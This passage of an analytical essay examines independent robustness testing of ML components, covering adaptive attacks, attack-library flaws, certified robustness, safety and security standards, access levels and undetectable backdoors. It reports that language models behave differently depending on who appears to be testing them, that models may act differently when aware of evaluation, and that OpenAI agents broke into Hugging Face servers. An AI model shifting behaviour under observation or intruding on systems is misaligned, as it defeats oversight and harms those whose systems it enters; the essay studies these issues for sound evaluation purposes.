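The bound is valid only if the attempts come from a fixed source. If an evaluator tests 1,000 sticker patterns from a program that prints them at random, and all of them fail, the evaluator can be fairly sure that fewer than 0.3% of the program's patterns work. But an attacker needs only one working pattern, and if the program can print a billion, as many as three million might still work.

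After each failure, an adaptive attacker looks at how the classifier's scores moved and changes the next pattern accordingly, rather than drawing patterns at random. The five-hundredth attempt may have a far better chance of success than the first, as later rounds did in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, so there is no single probability $p$ to bound.

Repeating a fixed attack has a different limit. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* models it by letting $\Theta$ be the chance that one attempt finds a particular flaw, which varies from flaw to flaw. After $n$ attempts, the expected share of flaws found is

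$$C_n=1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\Theta)^n\big],\qquad C_n\to 1-P(\Theta=0).$$

Running a test for longer does not reveal flaws that its method can never find. An attack that follows useless gradients can be unable to find most of a model's weaknesses. The paper constructs two cases with the same average success rate per attempt, 10%, and the same correlation between attempts. In one case, repeated attempts would eventually find every flaw, and in the other they would never find more than 53%. An evaluator who knew only the average success rate and the correlation could not tell which case applied.

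Sampling theory does help with the narrower question of whether the result carries over to other signs. If the 1,000 test signs are a random sample of those on the road, the firm's measured 85% has a margin of error of about two percentage points for the same attacks. No comparable calculation covers attacks that nobody has tried, so the assessor has to judge how hard the evaluator looked and how likely a better attack is. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain part of such cases, since one can rarely be certain that a claim about safety or reliability is true.

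### Weak tools and narrow tests

Evaluators usually download their attacks from public software libraries, and the same attack can be strong in one library and weak in another. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers. It allowed each attack at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, and scored how close the attack came to the smallest change to the image that caused a misclassification in any of the attacks. No attack scored 100%, which would have required matching the best result every time.

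One of the attacks was APGD, a refinement of PGD that AutoAttack also uses. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the total change summed over all pixels, the original code scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used toolbox, scored 26%. The ART version restarted five times from random points, whereas the original started once, so it used up its allowance before looking for smaller changes. With a larger allowance, the gap might well shrink. On ImageNet, under two other limits, the original code scored only 36.2% and 39.1%, while a version in another library scored 95.9% and 97%, because the two versions optimised different quantities by default. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

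An honest outside evaluator who picked the wrong library could therefore overstate a component's robustness without noticing. If the developer had used the same library, the outside test would repeat the error and appear to confirm the developer's result. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise practitioners to check attack code carefully before using it, especially where a regulator will rely on the result.

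The vehicle maker could first test its evaluator by handing over several classifiers, some sound and some with weaknesses the maker knows about, and seeing which ones the evaluator breaks. That would give a rough estimate of the figure given as 15% in the worked example. The estimate would probably be too favourable, because known weaknesses tend to be easier to find than unknown ones.

A test can also be strong but too narrow. *Auto-ART* took ten models from the *RobustBench* ranking, which measures robustness when an attacker may change every pixel by a small amount, and added attacks with other limits, such as a limit on the total change across the image. Robust accuracy averaged over the different limits was 12.3 percentage points below the original figure, and accuracy under each model's worst limit was 23.5 points below it. A vehicle maker that chose a model by its *RobustBench* score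 would learn little about an attacker who makes large changes to a few pixels, for example with a sticker.

*Auto-ART* is the work of one independent researcher, who drew its account of evaluation practice from only nine sources. It ranks worst-case performance across several kinds of attack as the most serious gap in that practice. Another gap is that evaluators have often tried too few random draws when testing defences with random steps, and it recommends at least 50. It also questions whether a fixed set of attacks can serve as a proxy for safety at all, since new attacks routinely get past models that survived older sets, and no result comes with a guarantee of how long it will hold.

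### Models that respond to who is asking

The road-sign classifier receives only pixels, but a large language model often has information about who is testing it, because the software around it may supply the user's name or email address. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026), from the independent nonprofit lab Transluce, reported that models change their behaviour according to the user's supposed identity.

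The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the user's identity. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known AI researchers, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the public. They ran the main tests on two of Anthropic's Claude models. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, Claude reported about 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had said, and about 1.5 points less confidence that it could solve hard problems. The invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

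The average effects were small, but some individuals' names had much larger ones. On requests that were close to harmful, Claude gave substantive help 8.1 points more often than average to Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 13 points less often to Emily Bender, a linguist. An evaluator using Bender's name would have found the model more resistant to misuse than an ordinary user would, and one using Askell's name would have found it less so. Outright refusals did not change much on average. Zhong and colleagues also used Askell's name with 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence in their own behaviour to her than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

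Evaluators can hardly detect the effect by reading a model's reasoning. An older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field does not really know how to solve the problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think they are watching. Steinhardt objects that samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they happen.

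These experiments bear on how to design an independent test of a language model, though none measured how often a determined attack succeeds. Outsiders have an advantage over the developer's staff if they use accounts with ordinary names, but they lose some of it if they log in with the address of a well-known safety organisation. An evaluator can run the same attacks under several identities and report the worst result, much as a careful tester of image classifiers runs several attacks and reports the worst result.

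### Does an outside pass create false confidence?

Opponents of a mandate can argue that independent testing may do harm, because customers will read "independently tested" as "secure" and drop other precautions. The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose a map that records stop signs makes nine in ten weak classifiers harmless. Vehicle makers that have only the developers' tests keep the map, so 56 of the 560 weak classifiers they accept are dangerous. Independent testing reduces the 560 to 84, but if the makers trust the result enough to remove the map, all 84 are dangerous and the public is worse off than without the independent test. If they keep the map, only about eight are dangerous.

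Whether customers behave like this is unknown. *Auto-ART* found no studies in its sources of how practitioners interpret robustness reports. A developer's own figure of 85% can mislead in the same way, though a customer is more likely to relax after an outsider has confirmed it. The objection applies most to a certificate marked only "pass", and less to a result reported with its limits.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* asks for a fixed version, configuration, property, set of assumptions and period before anyone makes a claim. For the road-sign classifier, with invented details, the evaluator might write:

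- **Component:** version 3.2 of the classifier, together with the vehicle's own image processing.
- **Result:** robust accuracy of 82% on 1,000 signs that the firm had never seen.
- **Threat model:** stickers over at most a tenth of each sign, by an attacker who knows the model's weights.
- **Attack budget:** two specialists for ten days, and the names, versions and settings of all attack software.
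- **Date:** 1 December 2026.
- **Expiry:** after twelve months, after any change to the weights or the image processing, or as soon as somebody publishes an attack that defeats a similar defence.
- **Open defeaters:** the evaluator and the firm used the same attack library, and nobody tested stickers at night.

The measured 82% remains a correct record of how the classifier performed against those attacks. As attackers learn, though, it becomes weaker evidence that the classifier would get 80% of signs right against *any* attacker within the threat model. A calendar date alone is a poor guide to when the result stops being reliable. A new attack eventually appeared for the Ensemble Diversity defence, but one may appear within a week of a test, and a small retraining run can invalidate the result the next day.

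Recording open defeaters keeps doubts from being lost between the evaluator's report and the customer's decision. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that developers document defeaters inconsistently, which lets them game audits and project false confidence. Their proposed card records who raised the doubt and with what expertise, which version and operating conditions it applies to, what risk remains after any fix, and what should trigger another review. It also keeps challenges that reviewers rejected, because a later reader may want to know why they were rejected. Gohar and colleagues have tried the card on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

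Outside evaluators sometimes report such doubts about their own favorable results. Apollo Research found low rates of deception when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it also said it could not rule out that the rates were low partly because the model was aware of being tested. A developer that cited only the low rates would be omitting an unresolved defeater from its assurance case.

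Expiry conditions on a test result work only if the vehicle maker has someone who follows new attacks and has the authority to suspend a component when its result expires. Otherwise, the objection about false confidence still holds.

### What a mathematical guarantee settles

For some components, developers can replace part of the attack evidence with certified robustness, a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the model's answer. Write $\mathrm{CA}(f)$ for the share of test images that the model gets right and for which such a proof exists. In the notation used earlier for robust accuracy,

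$$\mathrm{CA}(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{RA}(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{RA}_A(f).$$

If the firm could prove robustness for 62% of its signs and its attacks failed on 85%, the true share of robust signs would lie between those figures, and the claim of 80% would remain unsettled. If it could prove robustness for 80%, the defeater "the developer's attacks were too weak" would no longer apply, because the proof would not depend on the attacker's skill.

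There are two main ways to get such a proof. In the first, a program called a verifier starts from the range of values each pixel may take and works out, layer by layer, the range each unit in the network can reach. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other, the proof is complete. If the ranges are too wide to tell, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, which can take a very long time on a large network.

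The second method, randomised smoothing, suits larger models. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the model classify each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label's true share of the vote is at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, no change smaller than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $r$ is the straight-line distance between two images, with each pixel value counted as one dimension. The 3/n bound is valid for this calculation because the developer controls the source of the noise and no attacker can adapt it. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the developer can be 95% confident that $p$ is at least about 0.997. With $\sigma=0.25$, that gives $r\approx 0.69$.

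A change of that distance, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, alters each value by only about a hundredth of the brightness scale. A sticker that covers a tenth of the photograph and changes everything under it by half the scale has a distance of about 8.8, more than twelve times the limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee also wouldn't cover a hidden trigger like the yellow square if the square lay outside the permitted changes.

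So the choices of permitted changes and test images remain open to dispute. The software that produces the proof may also be faulty. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tested verifiers on problems in which its developers had hidden successful attacks, and exposed bugs in three established tools. One was α,β-CROWN, whose developers fixed the fault and went on to win the 2026 round of an annual contest for verifiers. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The report on it by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

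Rounding causes further trouble, because proofs assume exact numbers and computers store approximate ones. The contest's earlier rules could in principle accept both one tool's proof that a network was safe and another tool's attack on the same network. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026, but they acknowledge that very close cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit rounding to violate robustness guarantees, though its authors knew of no certified system in use at the time.

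A dishonest developer can also exploit rounding errors. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) warns that a malicious company could produce fake certificates for a test set it had seen in advance, and offers a corrected procedure that adds almost no overhead for images. A customer who receives certificates therefore still has reason to ask an outsider to choose fresh images and repeat the proof with a different verifier, which takes much less ingenuity than inventing an attack.

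## How much independence do existing safety and security standards demand?

Most engineering standards require the reviewer to be more independent of the developer when a failure could do more harm. In safety standards, this reviewer usually judges the evidence rather than producing it. Attack testing by outsiders is routine mainly in security certification, especially under the Common Criteria scheme.

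### The IEC 61508 scale

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises too far. It ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. The level determines who may carry out the "functional safety assessment", a judgement of whether the system is as safe as it needs to be. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from a company that sells such assessments, reproduces the table from the current edition of 2010:

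| Level | Minimum | Preferable in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | |

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the stricter option is appropriate when the developers have little experience with similar designs, or when the design or technology is unusually complex or new. An ML component would often meet several of these conditions.

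An independent person can be a close colleague. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), American government guidance that draws on IEC 61508, requires only that the person be separate from the work under assessment and have no direct responsibility for it. An independent department must be separate from the departments that did the work.

Even an "independent organisation" can be part of the same company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required For Functional* reproduces IEC's explanation of the standard's note on this. A company may use its own staff if they belong to an internal organisation that is skilled in this kind of work and has separate management and resources from the main development. However, some companies may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person. If the road-sign classifier had to meet the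 table at SIL 3, a large supplier could use its own safety division, but a small firm would probably have to hire someone else.

Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) says the scale is meant to protect against self-confirmation bias as well as technical error. Intertek warns that many organisations find out late in a project that their assessors are too close to the delivery team. It sells SIL 3 assessments, so it has a commercial reason to stress the point.

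The assessor mostly reads documents and asks questions. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes spot checks of the main documents together with interviews or a workshop. One or two people typically prepare for a few days and then visit for a day or two. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) says assessors should ask whether the requirements are complete, look for evidence that the testing was effective, and recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. At the road-sign firm, a good assessor might ask why the threat model includes stickers but not projectors. They would not have time during a visit of a day or two to design a sticker attack and try it.

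### Cars and other autonomous products

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which grades risks from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most serious. (ASIL stands for automotive safety integrity level.) The standard requires "confirmation measures", which are reviews of key documents, an audit of the development process and an assessment of the safety achieved. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a trade article on the 2018 edition, sets out four degrees of independence for them:

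- I0: the measure is advisable, and anyone who carries it out must not be the author of the work.
- I1: the measure is compulsory, and someone other than the author must carry it out.
- I2: the reviewer must come from a different team and report to a different direct superior.
- I3: the reviewer must come from a different department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority over release.

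For the functional safety assessment, the standard sets the independence level at I0 for ASIL B, I2 for ASIL C and I3 for ASIL D. The document reviews and the audit check whether the developers followed the standard. As 42how explains, only the assessment considers whether the safety measures are good enough.

No government authority enforces ISO 26262, as *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (Schwierz and Forsberg, 2018) points out in a comparison with aviation. An accredited body such as TÜV SÜD can check a supplier's compliance, but the standard does not specify how the two should interact. For the road-sign classifier at ASIL D, the vehicle maker's safety department could therefore assess the firm's case and satisfy I3. The department would be independent of the firm, though it might share the vehicle maker's wish to launch the car on time.

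UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, focuses on the safety case itself. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor must be independent but need not be external. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team do the deeper technical review, which the standard calls self-assessment. Developers do not have to show the safety case to any third party, and the assessor's report states the degree of conformity without revealing the case's contents.

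Those answers date from September 2021. The second edition, from March 2022, revised the requirements on external versus independent assessment and on self-audit versus self-assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*. The 2022 edition evidently still distinguished "independent" from "external", but a third edition followed in 2023, so a customer who relies on this division of work should check the details in the current text.

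The road-sign firm's case could do well in an audit of this kind because it has a threat model, an attack report, even a recorded defeater, and evidence for each claim. But if its attacks were too weak, the firm would have to rely on its own experts to notice. The vehicle maker might never see the list of attacks unless its contract gave it the right to.

### Standards that separate the tester from the developer

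Some safety standards require independent testing. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sorts software by how bad a failure would be. At level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence. At level D, they must meet only 26, two of them with independence. But a second person at the same company can supply this independence.

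IEC 62061, the IEC's standard for the safety of machinery, has similar requirements (IEC, 2026). It covers independence in both software verification, which checks that each stage of the work meets its specification, and software validation, which checks that the finished system does what its users need.

IEC 61508 is about to move in the same direction. The draft of its third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has a compulsory annex that sets minimum levels of independence for verification and validation as well as for audit and assessment. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

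The new edition will also allow some ML components. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as prohibiting all AI in safety functions. The draft accepts AI that engineers can check with existing safety methods. It also accepts some AI that they cannot fully check that way, provided it meets a separate technical specification. A neural network that reads road signs would probably belong in the second group.

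None of this requires the independent tester to attack the classifier. The final text, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), requires developers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards and risks. It contains no other binding requirements on malicious action and refers readers to security standards. An independent tester could therefore meet every requirement in the annex by testing the classifier only in conditions such as fog and rain.

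Neither AMLAS nor ISO/PAS 8800 ensures that independent testers try strong attacks. AMLAS keeps the verification images from the developers and lets the separation between the development and verification teams increase with how critical the model is. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, also calls for test data separate from the training data, but does not reserve verification for an outside body. It deals mainly with errors and shortcomings in the AI component, not with attackers. Under either document, a second team at the road-sign firm could hold back 1,000 images and run the final test with only weak attacks.

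The kind of independence a second team has also matters. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), in a discussion of software written by AI agents, notes that IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technically independent testers form their own understanding of the problem and do not simply trust the developer's tools. Managerial independence lets them decide what to test and how, and financial independence means that the developer does not control their budget. A rival laboratory that uses the same attack library as the developer has managerial and financial independence but little technical independence.

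*Who Verifies the Builder?* also cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of the same program tended to fail on the same inputs. Technical independence is therefore the most important kind for a robustness test, but the independence scales in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 mostly cover reporting lines, resources and responsibilities.

### Common Criteria, where the evaluator attacks

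Common Criteria is an international standard for the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The developer first writes a "security target", which states what the product protects and against which threats. A laboratory licensed under a national scheme then examines and attacks the product. Finally, a certification body, traditionally a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate for that version of the product. (Under the European Union's scheme, private bodies can also certify products at the lower of two levels.)

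The laboratory doesn't rely on the developer's test report. At all but the lowest level, it repeats at least a sample of the developer's tests, and it devises some of its own. It also looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. How hard it looks depends on the evaluation assurance level (EAL):

| Level | Where the laboratory looks for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
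| EAL1 | Public sources | Basic |
| EAL2–3 | Public sources and design documents | Basic |
| EAL4 | The above and source code, in a focused search | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | The same material, in a methodical search | Moderate |
| EAL6–7 | The same material, in a more advanced methodical search | High |

The evaluators rate each possible attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it would need. An attack does not count against the product if it would need more than the chosen level of attacker has. A certificate means that a licensed laboratory looked for attacks within a stated range of difficulty and found none that worked. The laboratory may have missed one, but the reader knows roughly how strong an attacker the evaluators considered.

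At EAL4, the laboratory would study the road-sign classifier's design and code, look for sticker patterns that exploit its particular weaknesses, and rate how hard each pattern was to find. Unlike a smart card, which fails if it gives up its secret key once, the classifier misreads 40 of 1,000 signs without any attack, so its security target would need a threshold such as 80% robust accuracy. The rating system would also have to change to account for attacks that are hard to invent but easy to copy. A specialist might need three weeks and a powerful computer to find a sticker pattern, after which anyone with a printer could use it.

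The Common Criteria standard describes what an evaluator must do, but the requirement to use an outside laboratory comes from national schemes and from customers who insist on a certificate. This fits a general ISO and IEC drafting rule that the developer, the customer or a third party should each be able to check whether a product conforms. That rule may partly explain why ISO 26262 does not require outside firms, alongside any judgement that they are unnecessary. A regulator or a vehicle maker could require an outside attacker on top of the existing standards without waiting for a committee to rewrite them.

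### Do the reasons carry over to a component under attack?

The case for an independent judge applies just as strongly to ML components, because the people who built a classifier may overrate the evidence that it can handle fog or a criminal attack. It is harder to say whether safety engineers' reasons for leaving most testing to the developer also apply.

One reason is that the specification largely determines how a safety test is done. If two competent teams measure a car's braking distance from 100 km/h on the same wet track, they should get about the same answer, so an assessor can read the procedure and know fairly well what the result means. The result of an attack test depends on how good the attacks were, so an assessor learns much less from reading the procedure.

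Another reason is that the physical world does not respond to the test. Fog forms regardless of which signs the classifier is most likely to misread, so a test plan written in advance can represent the fog that drivers will meet. But an attacker deliberately looks for those signs and learns from each failed attempt, so a fixed plan may protect the classifier only against the attacks it includes.

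Safety engineers also accept that nobody can count the design errors left in a complex system. As Schwierz and Forsberg explain, standards therefore prescribe a disciplined process and rely on expert judgement. This approach partly carries over to robustness testing, since a failed attack is evidence only to the extent that someone worked hard on it. However, the effort that matters here goes into trying to break the component, and documents record it poorly. For example, the statement "We ran PGD for 50 steps" gives little indication of whether 50 steps were enough.

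An expert assessor could catch many bad tests without running any attacks. In the Ensemble Diversity case, the published figures alone made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. An assessor with the same knowledge could have told the developers to strengthen their attack, which would have exposed most of the weakness. So an independent assessor who understands attacks, and can refuse a case until the developer runs better ones, would provide much of the benefit of an outside attacker. But the assessments that IEC 61508 and UL 4600 describe do not ensure that the assessor has this knowledge. The 61508 Association says that assessors need to understand the work deeply enough to see what is missing, which for this component would mean having experience of attacking classifiers.

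The sliding scale also seems worth keeping, since a classifier that sorts holiday photographs does not need the same scrutiny as one that stops a lorry. But ISO 26262 sets the ASIL by how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver can regain control. If a stop sign is seldom hidden behind a blind bend, the rating may be low. An attacker can choose that sign, on a night when the driver has little time to react. If the vehicle maker used the ASIL to decide how independent the attack testing should be, it could assign the least independent tester to the signs an attacker would pick first.

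## Can outsiders test well without the access and knowledge that insiders have?

Outsiders can test an ML component well if they have its weights, its code and someone to answer their questions. Without these, they can still find faults, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of robustness.

The objection to a mandate starts from that weakness. Suppose the vehicle maker sends the road-sign classifier to an outside laboratory as a sealed program that takes images and returns labels. The laboratory has no weights, so it cannot calculate gradients. It has no training data to search for yellow squares, and no defence code to design an adaptive attack around. It also doesn't know how the car's camera crops and compresses each image, or what the car does with the label. If every attack fails, the laboratory may simply have lacked the information to find one that works. If an attack succeeds,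 the firm can reply that it would never work on a real road. The firm's own engineers have all this information, so a mandate could lead customers to trust a badly informed test over a well-informed one.

### What each level of access allows

How much of this is true depends on what the developer hands over. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which tests each kind of access makes possible:

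| Access | What the evaluator gets | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets, attacks by hand, attacks borrowed from another model, searches guided by outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | All of the above, and searches guided by that information |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain | All of the above, gradient attacks, attacks on internal states, study of how the model works |
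| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results, help from staff | Checks of data and methods, tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three. An evaluator could read all the firm's records without being able to run the classifier, or the reverse.

An evaluator with black-box access can find faults but, as with any attack test, cannot show that none remain. One common way to make up for the missing gradients is to attack a similar model whose weights are available, then try the resulting inputs on the real target. According to Casper and colleagues, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on an open model.

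The other is to estimate the gradient from the model's scores. The evaluator changes one pixel value by a small amount $h$ and sees how much the loss moves:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\approx\frac{L(x+h\,e_j)-L(x)}{h}.$$

Here $e_j$ is a change to the $j$-th value alone. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient takes 3,073 queries, and an attack of 50 steps takes about 154,000 for a single image. An evaluator who has the weights can calculate each gradient in one backward pass through the network. Evaluators without them can save queries by changing many values at once, but this makes the estimate rougher. If the sealed program returns only the word "stop", the evaluator learns almost nothing until the label changes.

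White-box access removes this burden and adds new kinds of test. For example, the evaluator can alter the numbers inside the network directly instead of searching for an image that produces the same change. Casper and colleagues note that this makes some hidden faults, including backdoors, easier to find. The evaluator would still have to check that some real image can cause any failure found this way. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes did better with attacks that use only queries than with gradient-based ones, but an evaluator who has the weights can try both.

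Casper and colleagues argue that white-box tests are better at finding problems even in a system that the public can reach only through queries. An evaluator has perhaps two weeks, while attackers may have years, and deeper access makes up for some of the difference. The firm might object that no criminal will have its weights. To keep the result realistic, the evaluator can also try the images found with white-box access on the sealed product and report both figures.

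Outside-the-box access helps the evaluator decide what to test. An evaluator who has seen the firm's internal results can avoid repeating attacks the firm has already tried. Working code can also save the evaluator weeks of rebuilding the firm's setup.

### Why queries rarely settle a claim about poisoning

Access matters most for the claim that nobody has tampered with the training. An evaluator who doesn't know about the yellow square has little information to guide a search for it. If a trigger is a four-by-four block of pixels, each in one of eight colours, there are about 280 trillion possible blocks. Trying them all at 1,000 images a second would take almost 9,000 years.

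Blind search is the worst case. Real classifiers often react to rough copies of a trigger, and there are better methods than blind search. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) describes one that needs only a small set of clean images and the confidence scores the classifier returns for queries. It looks for backdoors that send every image with the trigger to the same label, much as the yellow square does.

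However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no query-based method can find every backdoor. In their construction, a dishonest developer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The developer can change any input very slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and the classifier then gives whatever answer the developer wants. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

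Access to a model's weights doesn't always help an evaluator find a backdoor. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with the weights and the training data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of proof to standard image classifiers, for an evaluator who has all the weights. Both proofs assume that certain calculations are hard, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

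The same problem affects evasion tests. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though a slight change to any input can fool it.

All these proofs concern a dishonest developer. An intruder who slips a few hundred images into the training set has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors planted through data alone to leave traces in the model. An evaluator with the weights and the training images therefore has a reasonable chance of catching an intruder, but has to check how the developer made the classifier to catch a dishonest developer.

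That check requires each training image and its origin, the training code and settings, the access logs, and the random numbers used in training. The random numbers matter because the best-hidden backdoors in the 2022 paper are made by tampering only with them, while running the agreed program correctly on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them together so that one honest server is enough. The developer would also have to prove that it had run the program correctly, which takes considerably more computation than the training.

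For a small classifier, the evaluator could instead repeat the training and compare the results, although rounding differences between machines may prevent an exact match. Either approach works best if the training follows a fixed procedure. A supplier that also chooses the data and the design has more places to hide something, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case unresolved.

### From published classifiers to cars and hospitals

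Retests of published defences answer part of the objection. Tramèr and colleagues had the source code for all thirteen defences they tested, which the developers had either published or supplied on request. They looked for likely weak points in the code before designing their attacks. The developers had all claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, so they could hardly call such an attacker unrealistic. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues offered every team either code or altered images to check the results, and all but one team accepted them.

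So evaluators can test a defence well without having built it. But these evaluators had nearly everything the developers had. Their success is a reason to give outsiders access. It isn't evidence that outsiders would do as well if they couldn't see inside the program.

Testing a published classifier also requires very little domain knowledge. The test consists of standard photographs and a limit on how far each pixel may change, both given in the paper. When a classifier is used in a car, the result also depends on the camera, the rest of the software and the rules for acting on each label.

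Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured how well attacks designed without access to a car's software work on that car. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from popular brands and drove them on the roof of a car park past stop signs and speed limit signs altered with stickers. They designed the stickers using three published attacks meant to make a sign undetectable, and two publicly available models in place of the cars' own software. Of 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car, 28 never worked. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks designed on one model and used on another.

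The other two combinations both targeted the stop sign function of the same car, and they worked in all three runs. One used an attack that had succeeded less than 20% of the time in its original paper. An evaluator who relied on the published figures would therefore have overestimated how vulnerable most of these cars were, while underestimating the vulnerability of this car's stop sign function.

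Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for the many failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there, which means they stored a detected sign until they passed it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a false sign has to work only once.

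A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an attack has the same chance $a$ of working at each of $k$ moments, and the moments are independent. Then

$$P(\text{hide a real sign})=a^k,\qquad P(\text{show a false sign})=1-(1-a)^k.$$

With $a=0.5$ and $k=10$, the attacker hides a real sign about 0.1% of the time and gets the car to accept a false one about 99.9% of the time. Moments on a real road are not independent, so the true gap between these rates would be smaller. A laboratory that tested the classifier alone would report 50% for both attacks, overstating the danger from stickers that hide a sign and understating the danger from fake signs.

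This supports the objection's point about domain knowledge. But Wang and colleagues were outsiders, and they discovered the cars' memory just by watching how the cars behaved. Earlier, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that outsiders with only black-box access had made altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

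The vehicle maker can supply much of the missing knowledge, since it knows the camera, the image processing and what the car does with each label. It could ask the evaluator to attack the classifier alone to find its weaknesses, then try the best attacks on the whole car. For a classifier that reads medical scans, the evaluator would need to know who can alter an image between the scanner and the software, and whether a doctor also looks at it. The hospital could provide this information, and may know more about it than the classifier's developer does.

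### How structured access works

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep weights and training data private, since competitors could copy them and criminals could use them to prepare attacks. Structured access lets outsiders run in-depth tests under controlled conditions without taking a copy of the model.

In the simplest arrangement, evaluators work on the developer's machines at its site, sometimes with full white-box access, and leave without a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts who visit facilities in person. Test quality suffers mainly because evaluators have less time and flexibility. An evaluator whose first attack fails may need a week to think of a better one, and the visit may be over by then.

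In the summer of 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI let three outside investigators work on site. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a research organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI decided which dates and questions were in scope and could remove non-public information from the report, but METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

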